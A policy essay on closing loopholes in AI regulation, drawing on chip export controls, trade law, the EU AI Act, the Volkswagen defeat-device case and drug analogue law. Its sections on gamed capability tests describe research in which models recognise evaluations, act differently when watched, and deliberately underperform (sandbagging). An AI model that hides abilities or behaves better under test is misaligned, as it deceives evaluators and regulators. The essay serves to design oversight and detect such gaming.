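The indictment's evidence of intent comes from the defendants' alleged conduct, not from anyone's design choices. The buyer, a Florida company called Janford Realtor, did no real-estate business. The defendants allegedly falsified paperwork, invented contracts and lied about the destination, and none of them had the required licences. Those are allegations, but such facts are hard to explain innocently. Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips* reports a second case, from December 2025, involving straw buyers and relabelled chips. Another participant in that network had already pleaded guilty.

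In July 2025 Cadence, an American company that sells chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Its customer was really the university under another name. The best evidence was an email a sales manager sent after the United States restricted exports to the university. It told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive.

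By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The same statement shows how long a case can take. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024, sought sales records from Nvidia in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, but the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

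The AI equivalents of these cases are false compute reports, accounts in invented names and contractors who conceal the real developer. A lesser-known export rule, § 764.2(g), would help against all of them. It treats a person's statements to the government as remaining in effect, so the person must correct them in writing when a material fact or intention changes. Under such a rule, a developer that told a regulator it would stop a run at 8 × 10^25 operations would have to report a later decision to continue. If it stayed silent, the regulator could prove a breach without showing that the original statement was a lie.

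### "Specially designed" and "designed or marketed"

Many export controls cover items "specially designed" for a controlled purpose. The current definition first includes an item if development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance or function, or if it is a part for a controlled product. It then excludes some of those items, such as ordinary screws and parts equivalent to ones in uncontrolled products. A part is also excluded if the company developed it for general use, but the company must prove this with documents from the time of development.

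The first step would suit some AI rules. Suppose a law covers models specially designed to help engineer viruses, and a developer trains a general model further on virus genomes, raising its score on a virus-design test from 20 to 80 percent. The extra training is peculiarly responsible for the result, whatever the developer calls the model. The first step would be less useful for a large general model, whose dangerous abilities may come from its training as a whole, without anyone intending them.

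"Designed or marketed" is easier to apply but easier to manipulate. 3A090 covers a chip not designed or marketed for data centres only if its TPP is at least 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,280. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,710. Its performance density was well above 5.92, so a data-centre chip with the same TPP and density would have needed a licence.

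The exemption spares ordinary gamers, which is a good reason to have it, but a buyer can still put many gaming cards in a data centre and do AI work on them. An AI law that exempted models "marketed for entertainment" would have a similar but larger gap, because changing a model's description takes almost no effort. The upper limit of 4,800 partly protects the chip rule, so any exemption based on marketing should also have a firm ceiling.

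Rules can also presume that an item is for the controlled purpose. Under the 2025 text, a factory that makes certain advanced chips for someone else must presume that they meet the top tier of 3A090 and are for data centres. It can rebut the presumption with figures from an approved designer, or with confirmation from the factory itself or an approved packaging company that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion). A customer's word is not enough. A law could similarly require cloud companies to presume that a very large job trains a covered model unless an approved auditor confirms otherwise.

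### Slightly altered products in trade law

Trade law addresses redesign more directly. When foreign producers sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices or with subsidies, the Commerce Department can issue an order imposing extra duties on a defined product. Producers then have a reason to change the product so that it no longer fits the definition. Under 19 USC 1677j, the department can extend the order to goods with "minor alterations" and to "later-developed merchandise".

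In *Deacero v. United States* (2016), an antidumping order covered Mexican steel wire rod with a diameter of at least 5 mm, and a producer shipped 4.75 mm rod. An appeals court upheld the Commerce Department's decision to include the thinner rod as a minor alteration. The ruling shows that a regulator with express statutory power can cover products that fall below an exact threshold. But in *Wheatland Tube v. United States* (1998), the same court refused to extend an order to a kind of pipe that the order expressly excluded.

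The department considers five main factors when it decides whether an alteration is minor, and it may also consider the timing and quantity of the imports. It does not have to prove that the producer intended to avoid the order.

Suppose an AI regulator has barred the sale of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP until the developer fixes a dangerous capability. The developer removes a few parameters, fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, gives it a new name and claims that the order no longer applies.

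| Factor in trade law | The altered model |
|---|---|
| Overall characteristics | Nearly all its weights come from the old model, and it gets similar test scores |
| Users' expectations | Customers expect the same answers and can switch without changing their software |
| Use | Customers use it for the same work |
| Channels of marketing | The developer sells it through the same online service |
| Cost of the alteration | The fine-tuning took 1 percent of the original compute |

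All five factors suggest that this is the same product. They would suggest the same, though, if the fine-tuning had removed the dangerous capability and the order had achieved its purpose. Cost is a particularly poor guide for AI, because a cheap change can make a model much safer or much more dangerous. The trade statute lets the department leave out an altered product if including it is unnecessary. An AI statute should make that exception the central question:

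> A model derived from a covered model is also a covered model, whatever its name and however small the change, unless the person who derived it shows that it no longer has the capability that led the regulator to cover the original.

This presumption is rebuttable, and the developer is well placed to rebut it because it can test its own model. For outsiders who modify published weights, the clause should apply only if they knew or had reason to know that the original model was covered.

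The test for later-developed goods would transfer less well. It compares the new product with the earlier one on general physical characteristics, buyers' expectations, ultimate use, channels of trade and advertising. It works for goods such as candles made from a new wax blend, which the courts considered in *Target v. United States* (2010). But most general-purpose chatbots have much the same uses and advertising, so the test could extend an order against one powerful model to hundreds of weak ones.

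The later-developed test's treatment of new functions is worth copying. New functions do not take a product outside an order unless they are its primary use and account for more than a significant proportion of its production cost. Under the same rule, a developer could not escape an order by adding a voice feature that accounted for 5 percent of the model's production cost.

A regulator could reasonably have decided either way on whether a minor-alteration rule covered the A800. Most of the factors favor coverage, since the chip had the same processor, buyers and uses as the A100. But Nvidia had cut the transfer rate by a third, whereas the difference in *Deacero* was only 5 percent. Because cases can be this close, trade law leaves the decision to an agency and gives companies a procedure for contesting it.

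The procedure is too slow for regulating AI. The trade statute requires the department to finish within 300 days where practicable, and importers can usually be charged duties from the start of the inquiry. Back payments would not help an AI regulator, which would need the power to keep the altered model off the market during a much shorter inquiry.

### Controls on use

End-use controls can cover items that fall below a technical parameter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required licences for certain items intended for a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer by its speed and the space it occupied, so a seller of A800s could need a licence if it knew the chips would go into a large enough cluster, even though the chips alone were permitted.

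A newer control deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100s would pass that threshold.

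At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, chips with that much computing power would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a model. The hardware threshold is therefore strict enough to slow a large training run without affecting small customers.

Several features of the rule address circumvention:

- The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these include digitally connected sites that share resources or balance workloads.
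- The control covers indirect access through an intermediary. It can also apply to chips already in a data centre if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- If a data centre will not or cannot explain who its customers are, the law presumes that the chip seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

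The presumption is the most useful of these for AI law. Without it, a seller could protect itself by asking no questions. But the presumption could exclude honest data centres that keep poor records, so a regulator should publish a short list of the records it expects.

A customer could still rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected operators. If it used all three for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but a company selling chips to one operator would probably not know about the other two.

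The Bureau of Industry and Security also claims that a 2023 control already covered some remote access. That control applies to chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country, a test the bureau repeated in guidance in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In November the bureau said that the phrase had always included a foreign customer using more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urged companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. A broad phrase lets a regulator respond to new arrangements, but announcing years later what it meant is unfair to companies that relied on a reasonable reading. An AI statute should let the regulator apply a new interpretation only to later conduct, unless a company concealed what it was doing.

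Licence conditions offer more certainty, because a company that accepts them knows what it has promised before it ships anything. The Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licensing some chip exports to China, including screening by the recipient to prevent unauthorised remote access. It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of that product's shipments to customers for use in the United States.

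### The 50 percent affiliates rule

A company named in export restrictions also has an incentive to act through a subsidiary. Historically, a parent's restrictions did not apply to a separate subsidiary unless the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the subsidiary too. The bureau changed this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, under which restrictions would apply automatically to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

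Like the Treasury's ownership rule for sanctions, BIS's 50% rule adds listed owners' stakes together and doesn't cover companies they control without owning enough. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally applies, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). An exporter that knows a company has a listed owner but doesn't know the size of its stake must find out, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies.

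The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement in which China suspended its own controls on rare-earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 the bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, to match an extension of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the bureau has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so the restrictions will return after that date unless the bureau acts again.

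While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listed company can use an unlisted subsidiary that does not automatically need the same licences, although other controls may still apply. The new data-centre control tests for both ownership and control in order to prevent avoidance through restructurings and spin-offs, according to its preamble. It therefore covers arrangements that the Affiliates Rule would miss even if that rule were in force.

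A legislature that wants its definition of an affiliate to last should put it in the AI statute itself. An agency can suspend its own regulation quickly, and a foreign government may be able to bargain for the suspension. If legislators want some flexibility, they could let the regulator exempt particular affiliates, with published reasons and an expiry date.

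## Protecting capability limits against gamed tests

Legislators mainly worry about what a finished model can do, which neither chip controls nor compute limits measure. Some drafters therefore add a capability criterion, a rule that applies to any model that performs at or above a stated level, however much compute went into it.

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, advise California to use compute as a first filter and then have evaluators test the capabilities of the models above the threshold. They argue that a capability measure is more closely tied to risk and adapts better to new techniques, though they concede that capability is harder to define and measure. They also want drafters to ask how easily a developer could game any proposed measure, but they discuss this only for compute, which they consider difficult to circumvent.

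Capability tests are easier to game, because a developer can lower a score without making the model weaker. The developer supplies the model, chooses many of the settings and often runs the test itself. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned, experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbot answers. That version ranked second, and the publicly released version later ranked 32nd. Meta wanted a high rank, but a developer under a capability limit would want a low score and could supply a different version just as easily. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company intended this.

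### How the EU combines compute and capability

The EU AI Act makes capability the legal criterion and treats compute as evidence of it. Article 52 contains most of the procedure, and the European Commission's guidelines provide the details.

1. **Presumption.** The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission.
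2. **Rebuttal.** The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. Safeguards are not a ground for exemption, because the Commission considers that the risks remain and still need managing.
3. **Decision.** The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or it learns that the decision relied on misleading information.
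4. **Designation.** The Commission may put a model below the threshold in the same class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. Duties start when the Commission informs the provider.
5. **Reassessment.** After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, giving objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

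The rebuttal step gives providers a reason to score badly. They have to show that their model is well behind the frontier, and their own benchmark results are the obvious evidence. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the argument gets easier for a given model as competitors improve. If tens of models exceed the threshold, as Bertuzzi expected, many providers will want to make this argument. The duty to correct misleading information helps only if the provider discovers the problem, which it won't do if it never checks whether its model underperformed. A drafter could allow low scores to justify an exemption only if an independent evaluator had tested the model with its safeguards switched off.

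Designation has a different weakness, because the European Commission has to find capable models below the compute threshold by means other than mandatory notification. Under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify until the Commission adopts benchmarks for the purpose. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation, but these are hard to judge from outside.

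In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that EU officials depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered them GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not yet given them access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about independent evaluations, and that it can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting.

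It is unclear whether the Commission designated any model in 2026. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but its page on Article 52 names none, and the August requests were not designations. A news report that a model "is classified" as a systemic risk may refer only to the compute presumption, which applies without a Commission decision. Drafters elsewhere should treat the power to designate models below the threshold as untested.

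### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

Vehicle-emissions law has the longest experience with products that perform differently when tested. American regulations define a defeat device as a control that makes the emission system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The main exceptions are for conditions that the official test substantially includes and for controls that protect the vehicle from damage or accident. The definition does not depend on the manufacturer's intent or on whether the car can recognise a test.

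Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, and about 11 million worldwide, with software that detected the official test and turned up the emission controls. On the road, some of the American cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. For more than a year the company blamed technical faults, but it confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of an earlier settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate owners.

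The ban on defeat devices was decades old by then, and Volkswagen had paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle an earlier case. Two other parts of the law are therefore at least as useful to a drafter as the ban.

The first is a duty of disclosure. A manufacturer seeking approval for a car must list every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any feature that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. It must also justify each device that makes the controls less effective. Failing to list a device is itself a violation. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight such devices in about 104,000 vehicles, while still investigating whether they were defeat devices.

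The second is testing that manufacturers cannot prepare for. A week after the agency made the Volkswagen case public, it told manufacturers that it would also test cars under normal driving conditions, but not which conditions it would use. The EU added road tests in 2017 and at first allowed new cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in them, because traffic, weather and portable instruments make road results less exact.

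Exceptions need firm limits. Volkswagen also sold cars in Europe whose software left exhaust cleaning fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C, and defended this as protection for the engine. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the exception for engine protection cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions. AI developers will want a similar exception for safety measures, and it could likewise expand to cover most normal use.

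### A defeat-device rule for AI

An AI statute could adapt all of this as follows:

> (1) A developer must not submit a model to a capability test if its training or configuration makes it show less of a listed capability in the test than in conditions reasonably expected in use. (2) Subsection (1) does not apply to a safeguard that the developer has disclosed under subsection (3) and the evaluator can switch off. (3) Before the test, the developer must list every control that can change the model's performance depending on the user, the account, the settings or the content of a request, and give the reason for each. (4) The regulator may test the version that customers use, without notice and under any conditions reasonably expected in use. (5) A developer owes a penalty for breaching subsection (1) only if it knew of the difference or ignored clear signs of it. Otherwise, the regulator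 disregards the lower result and may order a new test.

A developer that removes dangerous knowledge from a model does not breach subsection (1), because the model is then weaker in use as well as in tests. But if the developer publishes the weights, reasonably expected use includes further training by outsiders, and the removal counts only if it survives that training. Subsection (2) deals with filters. A developer may legitimately block virology questions from the public but not from approved laboratories, but an evaluator with an ordinary account would then measure the filter instead of the model.

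Unannounced tests are much cheaper for AI than for cars, because a regulator can open a customer account and ask the same questions the official evaluators used. The public version may refuse the dangerous questions, so the regulator should also compare it with the evaluated version on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as ordinary molecular biology. This comparison will not detect a model that underperforms only on dangerous subjects, and neither method works for a model that the developer uses only internally.

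The regulator must also separate a real gap from chance. If it gives each version n tasks, the number it needs to detect a gap of d is roughly

n ≈ 2 × p × (1 − p) × (2 / d)²

where p is the typical success rate. The 2 inside the last bracket sets the standard of proof: chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points at a success rate of about 50 percent, the regulator needs 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 / 0.05)² = 800 tasks for each version. A gap of 31 points, say 72 percent in use and 41 percent under test, would be obvious with 200. The statute should let the regulator set a tolerance, as the EU did for road tests, so that small differences don't start an investigation.

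The disclosure duty will only partly carry over to AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, and other engineers could read it. An AI developer can list the filters, hidden instructions and routing programs it has built around a model. But much of a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can read like ordinary code. If the model has learnt to behave differently when tested and the developer doesn't know, the developer can't disclose it.

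### Models that recognise a test

Researchers began to measure this problem systematically in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The researchers asked the models directly, so the study doesn't show how often models consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

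Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated examiner, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The problem was more serious with Claude Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 system card reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw so many remarks about testing in early versions that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

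In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding from its user that it had broken a rule. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

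These results are about how models behave, but a capability limit depends on what they can do. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a safety assessment will be too optimistic, but the model's virology score may still be accurate. There is less evidence that models deliberately score low. In Apollo's December 2024 study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99 percent of a set of multiplication problems after reading documents that gave it a reason to do well, and 34 percent after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The researchers had built the incentive into the test, and the model is now old. None of these studies shows a released model hiding a dangerous ability from an official evaluator.

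An evaluator might not notice if a model deliberately underperformed on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. A small amount of extra training on correct answers restored the weakened models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This matters less for a capability limit than it would in a fraud case, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do, and the higher score shows that whether or not the lower one was deliberate.

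### When nobody intended the low score

A ban that required proof of intent would have covered Volkswagen, but it would miss some of the ways an AI model can score too low.

| Cause of the low score | Ban that requires the developer's intent | Draft subsection (1) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer configures the model to do worse in official tests | Applies | Applies |
| Safety training teaches the model to recognise tests and to hold back in them; the developer did not intend this | Does not apply | Applies |
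| The model reads in its test materials that a high score will delay its release, and answers badly | Does not apply | Applies if the developer's training made it respond this way |

The last case is difficult because the test materials are part of the cause. The developer could argue that its training was ordinary and that the evaluator supplied the incentive. A regulator should not have to settle that argument before acting, so the statute should let it disregard any score it has good reason to think is too low, whatever the cause. Subsection (5) keeps disregarding a score separate from punishing the developer, as the anti-avoidance rule for the efficient developer did.

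A developer may prefer not to look for a gap between its model's performance in tests and in use if finding one leads to a penalty. The statute should therefore require developers to compare the two, keep the results and report any significant gap within a short period, such as 14 days. A developer that reported promptly would owe no penalty, but skipping the comparison would breach the duty even if the model turned out to have no gap.

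### The Analogue Act and "substantially equivalent capability"

Even if the score is protected, lawmakers must decide how high it must be for the law to apply. Drug law has faced a similar problem. It lists prohibited drugs by chemical name, and in the 1980s chemists began altering listed molecules slightly to make products that weren't on the list. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the reading that most courts have adopted, a substance is an analogue if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories, and either it has a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system or the seller claims or intends that it does. The law treats an analogue as a prohibited drug if the seller intends people to consume it.

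Critics say nobody knows what "substantially similar" means for a molecule. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado heard chemists disagree about whether one stimulant resembled a listed drug, and about how to decide. The court held the Act too vague to apply to that substance. Most other courts have rejected such challenges.

*McFadden v. United States* (2015) settled what the defendant must know. Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants known as bath salts in packets marked as not for human consumption. The trial judge told the jury that he only had to know the products were for people to consume and had effects like those of a controlled drug. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must show either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even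 if he did not know the law covered it. The Court added that this requirement reduces any vagueness in the Act.

An AI law should not copy the test of structure. Two models with the same design can differ greatly in ability, and two with different designs can perform equally well. Effect is the relevant part, and the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities already uses it by comparing models with the most advanced ones. But that comparison moves with the frontier, and a law against a particular danger needs a fixed point. It could name a reference model and define equivalence like this:

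> A model has substantially equivalent capability if, in a listed field, it completes at least 90 percent as many of the regulator's tasks as the reference model does, with each model using the tools and inference compute available to its users. A developer that relies on a lower score must show that the difference is not due to chance.

Suppose the reference model completes 60 percent of the tasks, so a model counts as equivalent at 54 percent. A developer's model completes 50 percent of a sample of 200 tasks. The usual margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be 57 percent, and the law would presume the model equivalent. If it still completes 50 percent of 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 3 points, and the model stays below the limit even with the margin added. Developers near the limit would have a reason to ask for more testing.

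Three kinds of measurement could support the comparison with the reference model. Success on realistic tasks is the most practical, if the reference model fails many of them. If both models complete 98 percent, the test can't show which is stronger. Trials in which people attempt a task with one model or the other come closer to measuring real danger, but they are slow and need many participants. Expert judgement of the models' work can help with tasks that have no single correct answer, if the experts don't know which model produced which work. A regulator should keep the real tasks secret but publish the fields they cover and a set of sample tasks, so that developers can estimate where they stand.

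*McFadden* suggests that a criminal version of the rule should require prosecutors to prove that the developer knew the regulator had classified the model as equivalent, or knew the test results that made it so. A developer that avoided testing would know neither, so the law needs a separate duty to test, perhaps for every model above 3 × 10^25 operations. Whether a model is covered should not depend on what its developer knows, and the regulator can extend coverage by designation, as in the EU.

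In July 2025 Congress permanently banned a class of fentanyl-related substances, which it defined by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule, a more exact test than similarity. Chemists can check whether a substance belongs to the class, but the ban also covers compounds that may be harmless or medically useful. An AI law that listed technical features, such as training on virus genomes, would be just as clear and would also cover some harmless models. A developer should therefore be able to get an exemption by showing that its model lacks the dangerous ability.

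## Finding and proving circumvention

Every clause discussed so far depends on facts that the developer knows best. To apply a counting rule, a regulator must know how much computation went into a model. For an aggregation rule, it must also know which companies did the work and who controls them. A general anti-avoidance rule or a splitting offence requires evidence of why the developer arranged the work as it did. That evidence can come from the developer's reports and plans, cloud companies, auditors and employees, but current AI laws use only some of these sources.

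| Source of evidence | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's compute figure | In the technical documentation, which the Commission can request; also in a notice if the model passes 10^25 FLOP | No duty to report it | No duty to report it, but a state office can add one |
| Planning records | The documentation must explain key design choices | No specific duty | No specific duty |
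| Cloud companies' records | No duty to report | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Independent audit of compute | No, but the Commission can have experts evaluate a model | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Yes | None in the Act itself |

### Developers' reports and plans

The EU requires the most documentation. Annex XI of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires a provider's technical documentation to state the computational resources used in training and the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". A provider that divided a project between two models would therefore have to write down a reason, which an investigator could compare with the provider's internal emails. The Commission can demand these documents and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover,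 whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

California's law is much weaker here. Under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer must publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban probably doesn't cover a false compute figure. The state has no routine way to learn which developers have passed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

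New York copied California's list but added two useful powers. Large frontier developers must renew their ownership statement whenever a frontier model changes owners. A privately held company's statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company or did so in the previous five years, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This would help a regulator trace a model that moves between related companies. The New York State Senate's text also lets the new state office consider further reporting requirements, so the office could probably ask for compute figures without a new statute.

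A notice is most useful if it arrives before training. The EU's two-week deadline can start before training ends because providers allocate compute in advance (Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's copy). Erben and colleagues compare six possible times for the notice, from data centre planning to the end of training. They prefer the point when the developer commits its chips to the main run, usually a few days to two weeks before it starts. By then the developer has specified the hardware, estimated utilisation and worked out the run's minimum and maximum duration.

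Such a notice also fixes the developer's plan in writing. If it later stops just below the limit, the regulator can ask what changed. But a developer that plans from the outset to stay just below the limit has nothing to notify. The duty to report should therefore start well below the limit, and a duty to keep records should cover abandoned plans too:

> A developer that plans to use more than 3 × 10^25 operations on a model must keep every budget, chip schedule and training plan for it, including abandoned ones, for five years after it last offers or uses the model. If it cannot produce them, the regulator may presume that the model passed the limit unless the developer shows otherwise.

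California already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, so the period is familiar. The presumption matters more, because without it a developer could benefit from deleting an incriminating plan.

### Checking the figures

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare the provider's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates with each other and with a third estimate based on electricity use.

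Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10^25 operations on Nvidia H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The reported run should have taken about 35 million chip-hours and 49 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the data centre's bills show 97 gigawatt-hours for the training cluster, the developer has to explain what used the other half. There may be an innocent explanation, such as running finished models on the same chips.

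This comparison can expose only a large lie. Estimates from hardware and from parameters can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly, and Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and reported 9 × 10^25 would easily escape detection. The developer also supplies most of the inputs, so it could make several false figures agree.

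A regulator can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since scaling laws link compute to performance. The estimate may be good enough for choosing which models to examine, but it is weak proof of circumvention, because a high score from a reportedly small model may only mean that the developer found a better method.

Auditors could do better by comparing the developer's logs with chip purchases, cloud invoices and power bills. None of the three laws requires this. New York's bill would have made large developers hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including source code. Experts can learn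 what a finished model does by examining it, but they can't reliably tell how many operations went into it.

### Cloud companies' records

A cloud company's billing records, which the developer did not write, show how many chips each customer had, for how long and with what network connections. A regulator can use them to calculate the most computation a customer could have performed. The amount used for any one model may be much lower, since a customer can use rented chips for several purposes.

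Erben and colleagues point out two other limits of cloud records. The records are less useful as a check when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and the EU would need help from other governments because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. As a modest alternative, developers could voluntarily obtain records from their cloud companies and offer them as proof of compliance.

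Records from a single cloud company also miss work that a customer has split among several companies, the computing version of structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that each company record a few quantities for every large job, such as total computation, speed and data traffic, without looking at the customer's code or data. The company would use these to classify each job as training, possible training or other work. Someone with access to all the companies' records would then add up each customer's related jobs and refer the customer for inspection if the total passed a set level. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest counting individual jobs of about 10^24 operations or more, so that the total includes the parts of a divided project.

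Their case rests on these assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- Those companies can measure the necessary quantities while protecting customers' privacy.
- They check who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, so a system that forces a concealed project to take three years or more has done its job.

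Seferis and Fist argue from these assumptions that the method would work. They did not test it on real cloud records, so nobody knows how many honest customers it would flag. They argue that extra false alarms are acceptable because few companies train at this scale. That is reasonable if an alarm leads only to a question, but combining jobs by customer could cause many false alarms. For example, a company that trains twelve unrelated models with 9 × 10^24 operations each reaches a total of 1.08 × 10^26, although every model is far below the limit.

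Shared reporting is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy, because it needs legislation in several countries or unusual cooperation between competitors. Some of the largest developers also own their data centres, and would have to report on themselves. The method would also miss chips outside the recorded system. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier, but that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that advances in distributed training could also weaken the method.

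### Whistleblowers

Billing records rarely show purpose, but an employee who attended the planning meeting may know it. In the EU, people who work with a provider can now report anonymously in any EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

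California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of it. It also protects "covered employees", whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report serious dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear who counts as covered and that the protection extends only to employment contracts under California law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

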